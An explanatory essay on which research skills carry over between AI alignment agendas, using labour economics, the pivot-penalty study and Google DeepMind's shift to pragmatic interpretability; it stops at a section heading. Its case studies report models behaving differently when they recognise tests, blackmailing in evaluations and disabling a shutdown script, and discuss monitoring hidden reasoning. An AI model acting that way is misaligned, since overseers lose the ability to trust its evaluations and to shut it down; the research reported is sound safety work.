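# Which skills carry over between AI alignment research agendas

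## Alignment agendas and the skills they use

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including systems that may come to outperform the people in charge of them. It is part of AI safety, which Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, defines as technical work to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes alignment in general as an open scientific problem, and researchers are taking many different approaches to it.

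Each of these ways is an agenda, meaning a line of research with its own problem, methods and standard of progress. The borders between agendas are loose. The *Methodology* of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes an agenda as something that spans several papers and organisations, whose members share methods, or aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The review sorts the field into about 70 agendas for 2025. Some are tightly organised, like the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, while others are hardly organised at all, like "iterative alignment", the everyday work of correcting models by adjusting their outputs. Several hundred people work on iterative alignment, and it has no leader.

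The compilers revise this map every year and keep a list, called the Graveyard, of agendas they know to be inactive. An agenda can end well before the careers of the researchers who trained in it. They then have to take up other work, where only some of what they know is useful. A skill is portable if it keeps most of its value when its holder moves to another agenda, and agenda-bound if it loses most of it.

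### Five agendas

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer, to work out how it gets there. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few directions, each of which ideally represents a recognisable concept. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) suggest using interpretability to search a model for misalignment before release, since a misaligned model could deliberately behave well in tests. However, they judged interpretability to be very far from providing the confidence that such a check would need.

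Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to split a task that is hard to judge into smaller ones that are easier to judge. Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge under rules, called a debate protocol, that should let honest argument win. Researchers have made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

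Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is, and related ideas such as optimisation, decision and abstraction. One of its puzzles is that no clear boundary separates a real agent from its environment. Its results include the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities over time.

Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it can finish long tasks on its own or whether it deceives the people testing it. Arb Research cautions that evaluators usually take a small number of samples from an enormous range of possible behaviour.

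AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and they design safeguards that prevent sabotage while letting developers get useful work from the model.

### Four layers of skill

Each of these agendas uses some skills that are much broader than others. The broadest are general techniques such as programming and mathematics. Someone who writes reliable code can build an evaluation or train a sparse autoencoder, and could also use that skill outside alignment research, for example at a bank.

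Research method is the skill of finding things out and communicating them, which includes designing experiments. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, focuses on it in *How I Think About My Research Process* and leaves programming and technical concepts to be learned elsewhere. He divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. He says a good experiment distinguishes between several plausible explanations. The researcher also has to compare a new technique with strong simple alternatives, look for bugs, and keep doubting a result that everyone would like to be true. None of this is specific to neural networks, and Nanda hopes the advice will apply to "any empirical science with short feedback loops", and perhaps to other fields. That would include most work on evaluations and control. The advice applies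 less clearly to agent foundations, where a theorist may spend months on a proof with no experiment to run.

Specialised technique is know-how that belongs to one kind of work, such as training sparse autoencoders, proving theorems about logical inductors or designing debate protocols. These are the natural candidates for skills tied to a single agenda, although each relies on more general technique. For example, a person who can prove theorems about logical inductors can prove other theorems.

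Another skill is research taste, the judgement about which problems to take up, how to scope them and when to drop them. For example, an interpretability researcher who gets a strange result has to decide whether to spend the next month on it, and no procedure will settle that. Nanda uses the term more broadly to include designing experiments and choosing what to put in a write-up. He thinks few people have much of this judgement when they start. They acquire it by trying things, predicting the results and checking their predictions, and a mentor can speed this up a great deal.

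Taste is the hardest layer to classify as general or specific to an agenda. Part of it looks like general good sense about evidence and effort. But Nanda says it also depends on "a deep understanding of the domain" and on knowing which of a field's problems matter, and some of that knowledge no longer applies when a researcher changes agendas. He doesn't say how much of taste is specific to a field, so it's unclear how much carries over.

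### Training for many employers, for one, or for an agenda

Economists have studied a version of this question. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, divided on-the-job training into general and specific training. General training is useful at many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use the skill in a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor trained at one hospital can work at another. Specific training, such as learning one's way around a particular organisation, raises a worker's output more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere. "Completely specific" training has no use elsewhere. Most training falls between the extremes, and Becker treats it as the sum of a general and a completely specific part.

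The distinction matters because it determines who pays for the training, and so who loses when the job ends. Becker puts this in an equation for the wage during training:

W = MP − (1 − a)C

Here MP is what the worker could have produced by working instead of training, C is the full cost of the training (including the output lost while learning), and a is the firm's share of the eventual return. If the training is completely general, rival firms will bid the worker's later wage up to the worker's full product, so a is zero and the worker pays the whole cost by accepting low pay at the start. If the training is specific, the firm loses its investment when the worker quits and the worker loses theirs when dismissed, so they tend to share both the cost and the return.

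Becker describes training that is useful to a set of firms, rather than to only one or to all of them, and training in an alignment agenda fits this category. His examples are carpentry, which raises output mainly in construction, and French law, which is of little use in the United States. Since no single firm could easily collect the return on such training, the trainee tends to pay for it, as with general training. But people who have it are less likely than others to leave the industry or country where it is useful, and in that respect it resembles specific training. By this reasoning, a researcher who has spent two years on one agenda's techniques can change employers without much loss, but bears most of the loss if the agenda ends.

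That holds only where several employers share the agenda. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and gave figures for each organisation. Added up by category, they show how unevenly employers spread across four of the five agendas:

| Category | Active organisations | Estimated full-time staff | Largest employer |
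|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | AI Security Institute (50) |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |

Scalable oversight has no separate category in these data and is counted under miscellaneous research. The counts are best read as lower bounds. The post lists each organisation under only one category, so the first row omits the interpretability teams that Arb Research lists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people at both companies also work on control. An academic commenter objected that many researchers do safety work at places that do not call themselves safety organisations, and the post's compiler agreed.

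Even so, an interpretability researcher who loses a job has perhaps a dozen other employers to try. Agent foundations had three, with eight people between them, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical group of about ten dropped out of the count in 2024, when the institute was listed among the advocacy organisations instead. Some smaller categories had only one employer, such as theoretical safety research, where the only entry was the Alignment Research Center, with four people. When an agenda has one employer, a skill specific to the agenda is in practice specific to that employer. Becker made the same point about an isolated company town, where all training is specific to the firm "no matter what the nature" because there are no other employers.

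A researcher can also lose the use of a specialised technique while keeping all their employer-specific knowledge. For example, someone who moves between Google DeepMind's interpretability, oversight and control teams still knows whom to ask and how the internal software works, but may no longer need the techniques they specialised in. A technique can also lose value while its agenda continues under the same name. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's page *Pragmatic interpretability* describes a strand of interpretability research that applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. People who specialised in complete reverse-engineering could find less demand for their skills there.

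### What "carries over" can mean

To claim that a skill carries over is to claim at least one of three things, and they can come apart.

The first test is whether the skill makes the person productive in the new agenda, as it did in the old one. A programmer who moves from interpretability to evaluations will probably pass it in the first week.

A researcher whose skills carry over to another agenda may still not be hired to work on it. In Becker's competitive market, such a person would find a job because firms bid for whatever a worker can produce. This may not happen in a field with a few hundred jobs. A theorist from agent foundations might be able to do good work on the mathematics of debate but find that no employer has a vacancy, or that every employer selects applicants by a programming test. Some employers also hire strong mathematicians who know nothing about the subject, and accept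 that they will produce little in the first months.

Such an employer is betting that the person will learn the new work faster than a beginner would. Becker points out that a French lawyer cannot earn an American lawyer's income just by crossing the Atlantic, since he would first have to learn English and American law. But he already knows how to read a statute and build a case, and may well need less time than someone who has never studied law. Whether faster learning counts as carrying over depends on who is asking. It matters most to someone like a researcher with six months of savings, who can afford three months of retraining but not two years.

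Evidence about one meaning of "carry over" can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. If pay falls after a move, the cause may be lost productivity or a shortage of offers. *How general is human capital?*, an economic study of the tasks people perform in different occupations, found that skills in the general labour market are more portable than economists had thought. People mostly moved to occupations with similar tasks, and increasingly so as they gained experience. Skill tied to particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of overall wage growth. These findings suggest that the similarity of the work matters a great deal. They are weaker evidence about alignment researchers whose agenda has closed, because people who choose their own moves tend to choose ones in which they lose little.

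There are three main views of what researchers keep when they move between alignment agendas. The first is that research skills mostly carry over, because programming, experimental method and good judgement are much the same whatever the problem. The second is that expertise does not carry over, because good researchers rely largely on detailed knowledge of one kind of problem, which is of little use on a different kind. The third comes from the economist Edward Lazear, who argues in *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003) that all skills are general but each employer wants its own mixture of them, so how much a worker loses by moving depends on how closely the new mixture matches the old.

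## The view that research skills carry over

The case for this view is that different agendas involve many of the same tasks. Whether researchers study a network's internals or a debate between two models, they have to get code running on a large model, choose a comparison that would settle the question, and write up the answer so that other people can check it. If these tasks make up most of the job, researchers whose agenda closes can still use most of what they know in another one.

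Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has explicitly claimed that research skills carry over. In December 2025, the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and had moved to a wider set of safety problems. The announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says interpretability researchers have "valuable skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well to important problems" outside reverse-engineering.

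The team argues that the reasoning stays the same when the subject changes. Activation patching, an interpretability technique, copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them alter the answer. The researcher must make sure nothing else differs between the two runs. Someone who studies a model from outside, by editing its prompt, also has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, and the team sees "not too big a difference" between the two kinds of work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) added that interpretability researchers have long experience of the pitfalls in explaining why a model did something when many possible causes are hard to separate.

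The claim covers tastes as well as skills, so it is stronger than a claim about programming ability alone. Nanda wrote in his guide to the research process that taste depends partly on deep knowledge of a domain. The claim is therefore easier to defend for engineering and experimental method than for taste.

### The three skills, task by task

In research, machine learning engineering mostly means running a model under unusual conditions and recording the results. The researcher loads the model onto suitable hardware, feeds it thousands of prompts, saves its outputs or internal activations, trains a small model on them, and repeats the process with different settings. Researchers spend much of their time debugging. A training run may fail to improve because the learning rate is too high or because the labels are in a different order from the examples, and both faults can produce the same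 flat curve. One way to tell them apart is to test the code on a smaller problem, such as learning ten examples perfectly.

Some of this work depends on the agenda. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its tools for saving and editing activations in JAX, a numerical computing library, and noted that the need for them was "not specific to the SAE project". The need is still specific to work on model internals. A debate researcher who only sends text to a model and reads the reply has little use for such tools, but still has to manage thousands of runs and find out why some failed.

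Experiment design means choosing the comparisons needed to interpret a result. A baseline is a simple method that a new one has to beat. A control is a case where the researcher already knows the right answer, which is often that there is nothing to find. A held-out test is data the researcher sets aside until every other choice is final.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show why held-out data matters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, and tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made the probes better. With many SAEs to try, one of them will do well on almost any test by luck. So the researchers chose the best method on one set of data and scored only that method on held-out test data. They did this on 113 datasets, with and without SAE probes among the options. Under ordinary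 conditions, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. If they had chosen the best method using the test data, SAEs could have appeared to help. A bank that compares ways of predicting loan defaults needs the same precaution.

Technical writing in research means stating a claim with its evidence and limits, so the writer has to decide how broad a claim the evidence supports. Kantamneni and his co-authors tested SAEs only as an aid to probing, and they wrote that they could not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

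The writer also has to make the claim understandable to people outside the agenda. Google DeepMind's team advises against evidence phrased only in interpretability terms. One example is the claim that some SAE direction has a causal effect and appears to represent a model's awareness of being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a model blackmails more often when researchers alter its activations with a vector made from test-related prompts. A reader who has never trained an SAE can understand a claim about blackmail and think of other explanations for it.

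### One researcher in three agendas

Joshua Engels worked in three of the agendas within about sixteen months. At MIT he was joint first author of the SAE study in February 2025 and of a scalable oversight study that April. By June 2026 he was a primary contributor to an evaluation at Google DeepMind.

The SAE study then tested harder conditions: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs showed no consistent advantage, although the researchers had expected them to help because a set of recognisable concepts ought to be a good starting point when data is poor.

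In the oversight study, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and of the system it oversees. They set up four games, one of which was debate, with a third language model as the judge. Each model received one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A judge rated J wins against debaters rated D with probability

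p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

so equal ratings give even odds, and a judge 400 points ahead wins about ten times in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. On another question set, ability made little difference to either role.

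The evaluation concerned DiffusionGemma, a language model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, whereas most models write one word-piece at a time. Between revisions it passes along numbers that people cannot read directly, and these might hide part of its reasoning. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests to measure how much a second model could learn about DiffusionGemma's reasoning from what it wrote, and did the same for its conventional counterpart, Gemma 4. The two models scored about the same, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning. Earlier research had found longer reasoning easier to monitor, so the researchers argued that the difference in length would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's score and was unlikely to explain its good result.

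| Step | SAE study | Debate experiment | DiffusionGemma evaluation | Same work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run models and collect data | Activations and probes for 113 datasets | Results for each pairing of judge and debater | Answers from both models to the same tests | Yes |
| Choose a comparison | Five ordinary probing methods | Models of different general ability | Gemma 4 | Yes |
| Guard against a false result | Held-out test data | Further question sets | Error bars, comparison of reasoning length | Yes, by different means |
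| State the limits | SAEs may help with other tasks | Debaters might collude | Future models may be less transparent | Yes |
| Use specialised knowledge | Which SAE directions to feed the probe | How to arrange a debate | How a diffusion model revises text | No |

Most of the steps involve the same work, as the view predicts. But in all three studies, other people had already done much of the specialised work. The SAEs came from two public collections, the debate setup followed a design other researchers had published in 2024, and the monitoring tests were already public. A researcher with good general skills can evidently move quickly between agendas when using existing tools. The three papers are weaker evidence that people who build those tools can do the same.

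Some of the skill that Engels appears to have carried between agendas may have belonged to colleagues. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark also worked on both of the 2025 papers, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the SAE study and the DiffusionGemma paper. Engels is also a selected example, since anyone who has published in three agendas has necessarily moved between them successfully.

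### Google DeepMind's change of direction

A team that changes direction is a better test of whether skills carry over than a single researcher who does, because the team may include people who would not have moved on their own. Nanda's team had aimed at a complete account of how a network computes its answers, and spent much of 2024 on SAEs before giving them lower priority. Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. The team was disappointed by its progress towards complete understanding. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments. Models had also begun to do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests.

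The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help make advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can measure success on models that do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For this North Star, it could be suppressing one current model's awareness of being tested. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

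Proxy tasks can be misleading. A lie detector might learn to spot only cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it ought to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that lied more carefully. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal. For work that begins from curiosity, it recommends exploring for a period fixed in advance (the team aims for two weeks but says the best length varies), then looking for a proxy task that would confirm the finding. If there isn't one, it advises trying another approach or project.

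These tasks matter for whether skills carry over because they replace a standard of progress specific to one agenda. The team used to judge SAEs largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with only a few directions active at a time, but even its specialists did not know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Someone from evaluations or control can also judge whether a model has stopped blackmailing people.

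The team also has a rule, which it calls method minimalism, of trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those have failed. Simple methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and training a probe. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which Nanda co-authored, supports the rule in one area by showing that simple methods using a language model could compete with SAE-based methods at finding differences between models. The rule makes it easier to enter a new agenda, since a newcomer can start with techniques that take days to learn, but it also makes expertise in complicated methods less valuable.

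#### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

In the team's favourite example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Its score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

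Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic responded with steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. As Nanda describes it, the team recorded the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one telling the model that it was in a test and one telling it that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents the idea "this is a test". They then subtracted that vector from the model's activations during the alignment tests, and measured misalignment was about 8%.

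Part of that rise could have come from the intervention itself. If the vector also contained a concept related to bad behaviour, subtracting the vector might have caused misconduct the model would not otherwise have shown. Google DeepMind's team doubts this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. The team also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The 8% therefore depends on the choice of vector, and is better taken as a sign that the 0% was unreliable than as the model's true rate.

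Here interpretability researchers repaired an evaluation. The DeepMind team thinks they were the right people for the project because they were used to working with model internals, although it does not count the project as interpretability, since the main result did not depend on understanding the model. So part of what carried over was a specialised technique, but a simple one, since a single pair of prompts was enough to make the vector. SAEs, which the field had put much more effort into, did no better.

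#### A Gemini model that resisted shutdown

The DeepMind team's own study of shutdown needed no access to model internals. A model worked through a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, requesting each new one. Before finishing the series, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. It could also see and disable a script called shutdown.sh. Models sometimes disabled the script even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks very much like self-preservation.

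Examining the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the maths and let the shutdown happen, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. To test this explanation, they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

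This fits the explanation well, although a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firmer order. The research group Palisade ran a follow-up and found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could not examine those models, and guessed that a model trained on coding tasks might treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

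The study is good evidence that interpretability researchers can do this sort of work. It is harder to tell whether their years in interpretability made them better at it. People who build evaluations routinely read models' reasoning and edit prompts, and might have reached the same answer just as fast.

### How far the case goes

The team judged its own success: it believes that the new approach "has already shown itself to be more promising", but doesn't compare its output before and after the change. Outsiders can use the team's later results to check this claim, at least in part. The team also says in the post that it has a lot of freedom to choose its work, which addresses the suspicion that it needed to look useful to Google.

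Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that look for differences in behaviour between two language models. An agent sends prompts to both models, reads the answers and tests its guesses over at most ten rounds, without seeing the models' internals. It found, for example, that one Gemini model kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for stories about brave people in various professions. As a control, the researchers gave the agent two identical models, and it seldom reported a difference. As a baseline, they built a similar agent that could question only one model. The agent that compared two models almost always did better on subtle changes, such as a different style of indenting code.

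The team also reported that the agent completely missed the intended change in a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agent did find other differences from the original model, such as shorter answers with less formatting, and spot checks suggested that these were real. The team blamed the trained model, concluding that its side effects were more noticeable than the intended change. This explanation is convenient for the team, but the spot checks give it some support, and the team provided enough detail for readers to disagree.

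The team later moved further from its old subject to study how training shapes behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes experiments on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The team trained these models on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and left out later stages such as reinforcement learning. On tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, the resulting models behaved much like the released versions. This surprised the team, which limits the claim to Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that the obvious remedy for bad behaviour, removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly, and considers seven possible reasons.

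These projects use baselines and controls and state the limits of their claims, as the team's earlier work did. They don't show whether people trained in evaluations or fine-tuning would have reached the same results sooner. Testing that would require giving both groups the same problem and comparing what they produced.

The team also chose problems that suited it. In his talk, Nanda says it started with everything that might help AGI go well, narrowed this to the problems it considers essential, then to those where interpretability researchers have an advantage over others, and finally to those it can study on today's models. We would expect the team's skills to carry over to problems selected this way. A researcher whose agenda has ended has to choose from the available job openings, few of which will suit them as well.

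The new problems may also have been easier. Google DeepMind's team says that a researcher can have a large impact far more easily by studying reasoning models than by working on SAEs, because fewer people have studied reasoning models. The team also has powerful models and a lot of computing power. A good result after the move could owe as much to these conditions as to the skills researchers brought with them.

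It is also unclear whether interpretability work taught these researchers their skills. The team calls the scientific mindset "hardly unique to interpretability" and suspects that the agenda has tended to attract safety researchers who already liked empirical science. Such people would bring that mindset to any agenda, but a newcomer who chose interpretability to acquire it might be disappointed.

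The team's change of direction was small. Its projects used to combine the use of model internals with the attempt to understand behaviour, and it now accepts projects that involve either one. Steering Claude was work on internals without much understanding, and the shutdown study was an attempt to understand behaviour without internals. The researchers kept their employer, many of their colleagues and much of their software. They did not abandon their old tools either. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a new collection of interpretability tools, including SAEs, for the Gemma 3 models.

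Other interpretability researchers were changing course too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's account of the field, describes researchers giving up hope of a single technique for understanding models. Different teams had mapped the same model and got different results, and the maps had mostly failed to beat simpler methods at practical work such as lie detection. The account contains little about what individual researchers lost or kept when they changed methods.

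Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic does similar applied work in a looser way. Its members may follow their curiosity for a month or two and use an objective task mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind's team attributes the Anthropic team's success to great research taste and to being among the first to examine the internals of each new Anthropic model. Someone who left for another employer would keep the taste but lose the early access.

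All of these moves were between kinds of experimental work with fast feedback. One critic of the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that planning for visible impact steers people away from them. The team had already acknowledged in the post that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. Experimental skills are harder to carry over to an agenda with slow feedback because there is little to use them on. An interpretability researcher who moved to agent foundations would still write clearly and doubt convenient results, but might work for months without needing a baseline or a held-out test.

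## The view that expertise stays with its subject

That researcher would also know very little about agent foundations. They would not know which definitions of an agent theorists have tried and dropped, or which attractive ideas tend to fail after a month's work. On the view that expertise stays with its subject, this sort of knowledge is most of what makes a researcher good. Skill in programming and experimental method lets someone start work in a new agenda, but it doesn't give them the ideas they need.

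People who study creativity often describe a new idea as a new combination of old ones, so a researcher has to know the old ones well. Anyone can look up some of this knowledge, such as facts and tools, but much of the rest concerns failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish and mostly learn about from colleagues or by failing themselves. For example, someone who has trained sparse autoencoders for two years may recognise a fault from the shape of a training curve, or reject a proposed improvement because a colleague tried it and it failed. Neither ability helps in designing a debate protocol. After moving to debate, this person has to learn how debates go wrong, and will meanwhile spend weeks on ideas that a specialist would quickly dismiss.

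### Immersion in conceptual problems

Some alignment researchers go further and think that progress on the field's most basic questions, such as what it means for a mind to have values, takes years of immersion or study, and that experimental work is no substitute.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, worked on the core problem of alignment for about a decade. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers to "dwell in the fundamental questions of alignment for however long it takes". He doesn't think they can get the understanding they need by reading. He recommends some of the less mathematical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment theorist, and not much else, because he thinks the field has not yet even stated its problems well.

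Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to do an exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which they sketch a design for a safe and useful AI, then look for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He advises doing this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He recommends that beginners practise on complete designs, since a plan for a single component can look sound only because its author has pushed the hard part into another component. After each failure, he wants them to try to draw a broad lesson. For instance, someone who decides that studying neurons is too indirect a way to understand human minds should ask whether the same objection applies to interpretability research on neural networks.

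Benson-Tilsen doubts that experiments can replace this because he thinks minds are too large and strange to understand by studying only the parts that are easy to measure. In the comments under his post, he compares the task to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon by eye, and some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations work is like mathematicians "screwing around", which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He doesn't claim to know a faster approach.

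Benson-Tilsen says that his advice is not the consensus, that he offers no evidence for it, and that he doesn't know whether his mentoring has worked. The advice also partly supports the opposing view, because a person could use the habits of inventing proposals, breaking them and generalising from the failures in any conceptual agenda, and he tells mentors to keep their guidance as abstract as they can. If he is right, the researcher's stock of broken proposals, and the concepts they formed while breaking them, stay with the subject. That stock would also be hard to show to an employer. He warns that the most important problems are hard to explain to outsiders, so people who work on them get less funding and fewer positions.

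John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, also thinks that most of the field avoids the hard problems, and explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. He imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. As this pattern repeats across the field, most people end up working on whatever yields results, whether or not it matters.

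Wentworth believes some people can make progress on the hard problems, but that doing so takes roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. He thinks a doctorate in machine learning does not usually provide this. He has tried to train people and concluded that there "just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". His evidence is his own experience, including a theory conference where many attendees seemed to him to see ways to approach the problems. He doesn't compare what physicists and machine learning researchers have achieved in alignment, and he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, a claim he expects most of its members to dispute.

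Wentworth's argument gives little support to the claim that expertise stays with its subject. If he is right, years of running experiments on language models are poor preparation for conceptual work. But the years of study he has in mind are mostly in physics, and he wants physicists to move into alignment, a very large change of subject. He evidently expects the most valuable part of their training to carry over.

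### Measuring a change of subject

The evidence is much better on what happens when scientists in general change subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how much millions of papers differed from their authors' earlier work and how often other researchers cited them. An earlier version came out in 2024 as *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*.

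Their measure, pivot size, depends on which journals a researcher cites. They count how many of a new paper's references go to each journal, and do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. Each set of counts forms a vector, with one number for each journal. Pivot size is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

pivot size = 1 − (new · past) / (|new| × |past|)

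The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites only journals the author had not cited in that period.

Suppose an author's past citations were split evenly between journals A and B, and the new paper cites only A. The past vector is (0.5, 0.5) and the new one is (1, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.5. The past vector has length √0.5, or about 0.71, and the new one has length 1. The cosine is 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.71, and the pivot size is 0.29. If the new paper had split its citations evenly between A and a journal C that the author had never cited, the pivot size would have been 0.5.

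The researchers give real examples from 2020, all about COVID-19. A paper on isolating the new virus had a pivot size of 0.18 for an author who had recently studied a related coronavirus in camels. A vaccine paper scored 0.51 for an author who had worked on HIV and influenza. The largest pivot, 0.95, was for an author who wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID-19 after several papers on crime.

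Pivot size measures how far an author's subject moved, but a skill can carry over even when that distance is large. The last author's earlier papers include one on "self-exciting processes" in urban crime, in which each event makes further events more likely, and another on how viruses spread through networks. Someone with this background could probably use much of the same mathematics on an epidemic.

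### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers, published from 1970 to 2015, into twenty equal groups by pivot size. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% for citations among papers from the same field and year. They found that 7.4% of papers in the group with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest, and the rate fell steadily in between. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It appears in 93% of fields and has grown steeper over the past five decades.

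Two results count against the idea that outsiders take more risks but produce more breakthroughs. The tenth of papers with the smallest pivots were three to seven times as likely to be very highly cited as the tenth with the largest, depending on the citation threshold, the strictest being the top 0.1%. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published as articles, compared with only about two-thirds of those with the largest.

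These comparisons partly reflect which researchers pivot. If weaker researchers change subject more often, their papers will lower the hit rate for large pivots even if changing subject does no harm. So the team also compared each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's lowest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of their work, and their highest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. That gap of 3.9 points is smaller than the 5.2 points found across all researchers.

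The difference was larger in a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, whose authors had published more than once in the same journal. For these, the team estimated how the chance of a hit changed as pivot size went from 0 to 1:

| Papers compared | Change in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| All papers in the sample | −7.5 points |
| Papers by the same author | −4.1 points |
| Papers by the same author in journals of the same field | −4.3 points |
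| Papers by the same author in the same journal | −3.1 points |

Comparing each researcher only with themselves removes nearly half of the penalty for changing subject. Restricting the comparison to a single journal makes the remaining penalty about 26% less steep. Researchers who change subject usually also change readers, and may go from being well known to being unknown, whereas papers by one person in one journal should have much the same readers. The 26% reduction is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the remaining penalty comes from reputation and audience, and it leaves most of that penalty in place.

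A study of biomedical researchers also supports this view. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that researchers whose specialisation increased by one standard deviation received about 25.7% more citations per paper, although the benefit was smaller for those who published a lot. Hill and colleagues found the penalty among both junior and senior researchers, while *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others early in their careers and more later.

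It is harder to show that lost expertise causes the penalty. Most high-impact papers rely heavily on familiar combinations of earlier work and add a few unusual ones. High-pivot papers have plenty of unusual combinations but few familiar ones, and Hill and colleagues take this as a sign that the papers' authors lack grounding in the new area. But when they compared papers that were almost equally conventional by this measure, the penalty was about as large as before. So if missing knowledge explains the penalty, it is mostly knowledge that this measure doesn't capture.

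### Researchers pushed or pulled into new subjects

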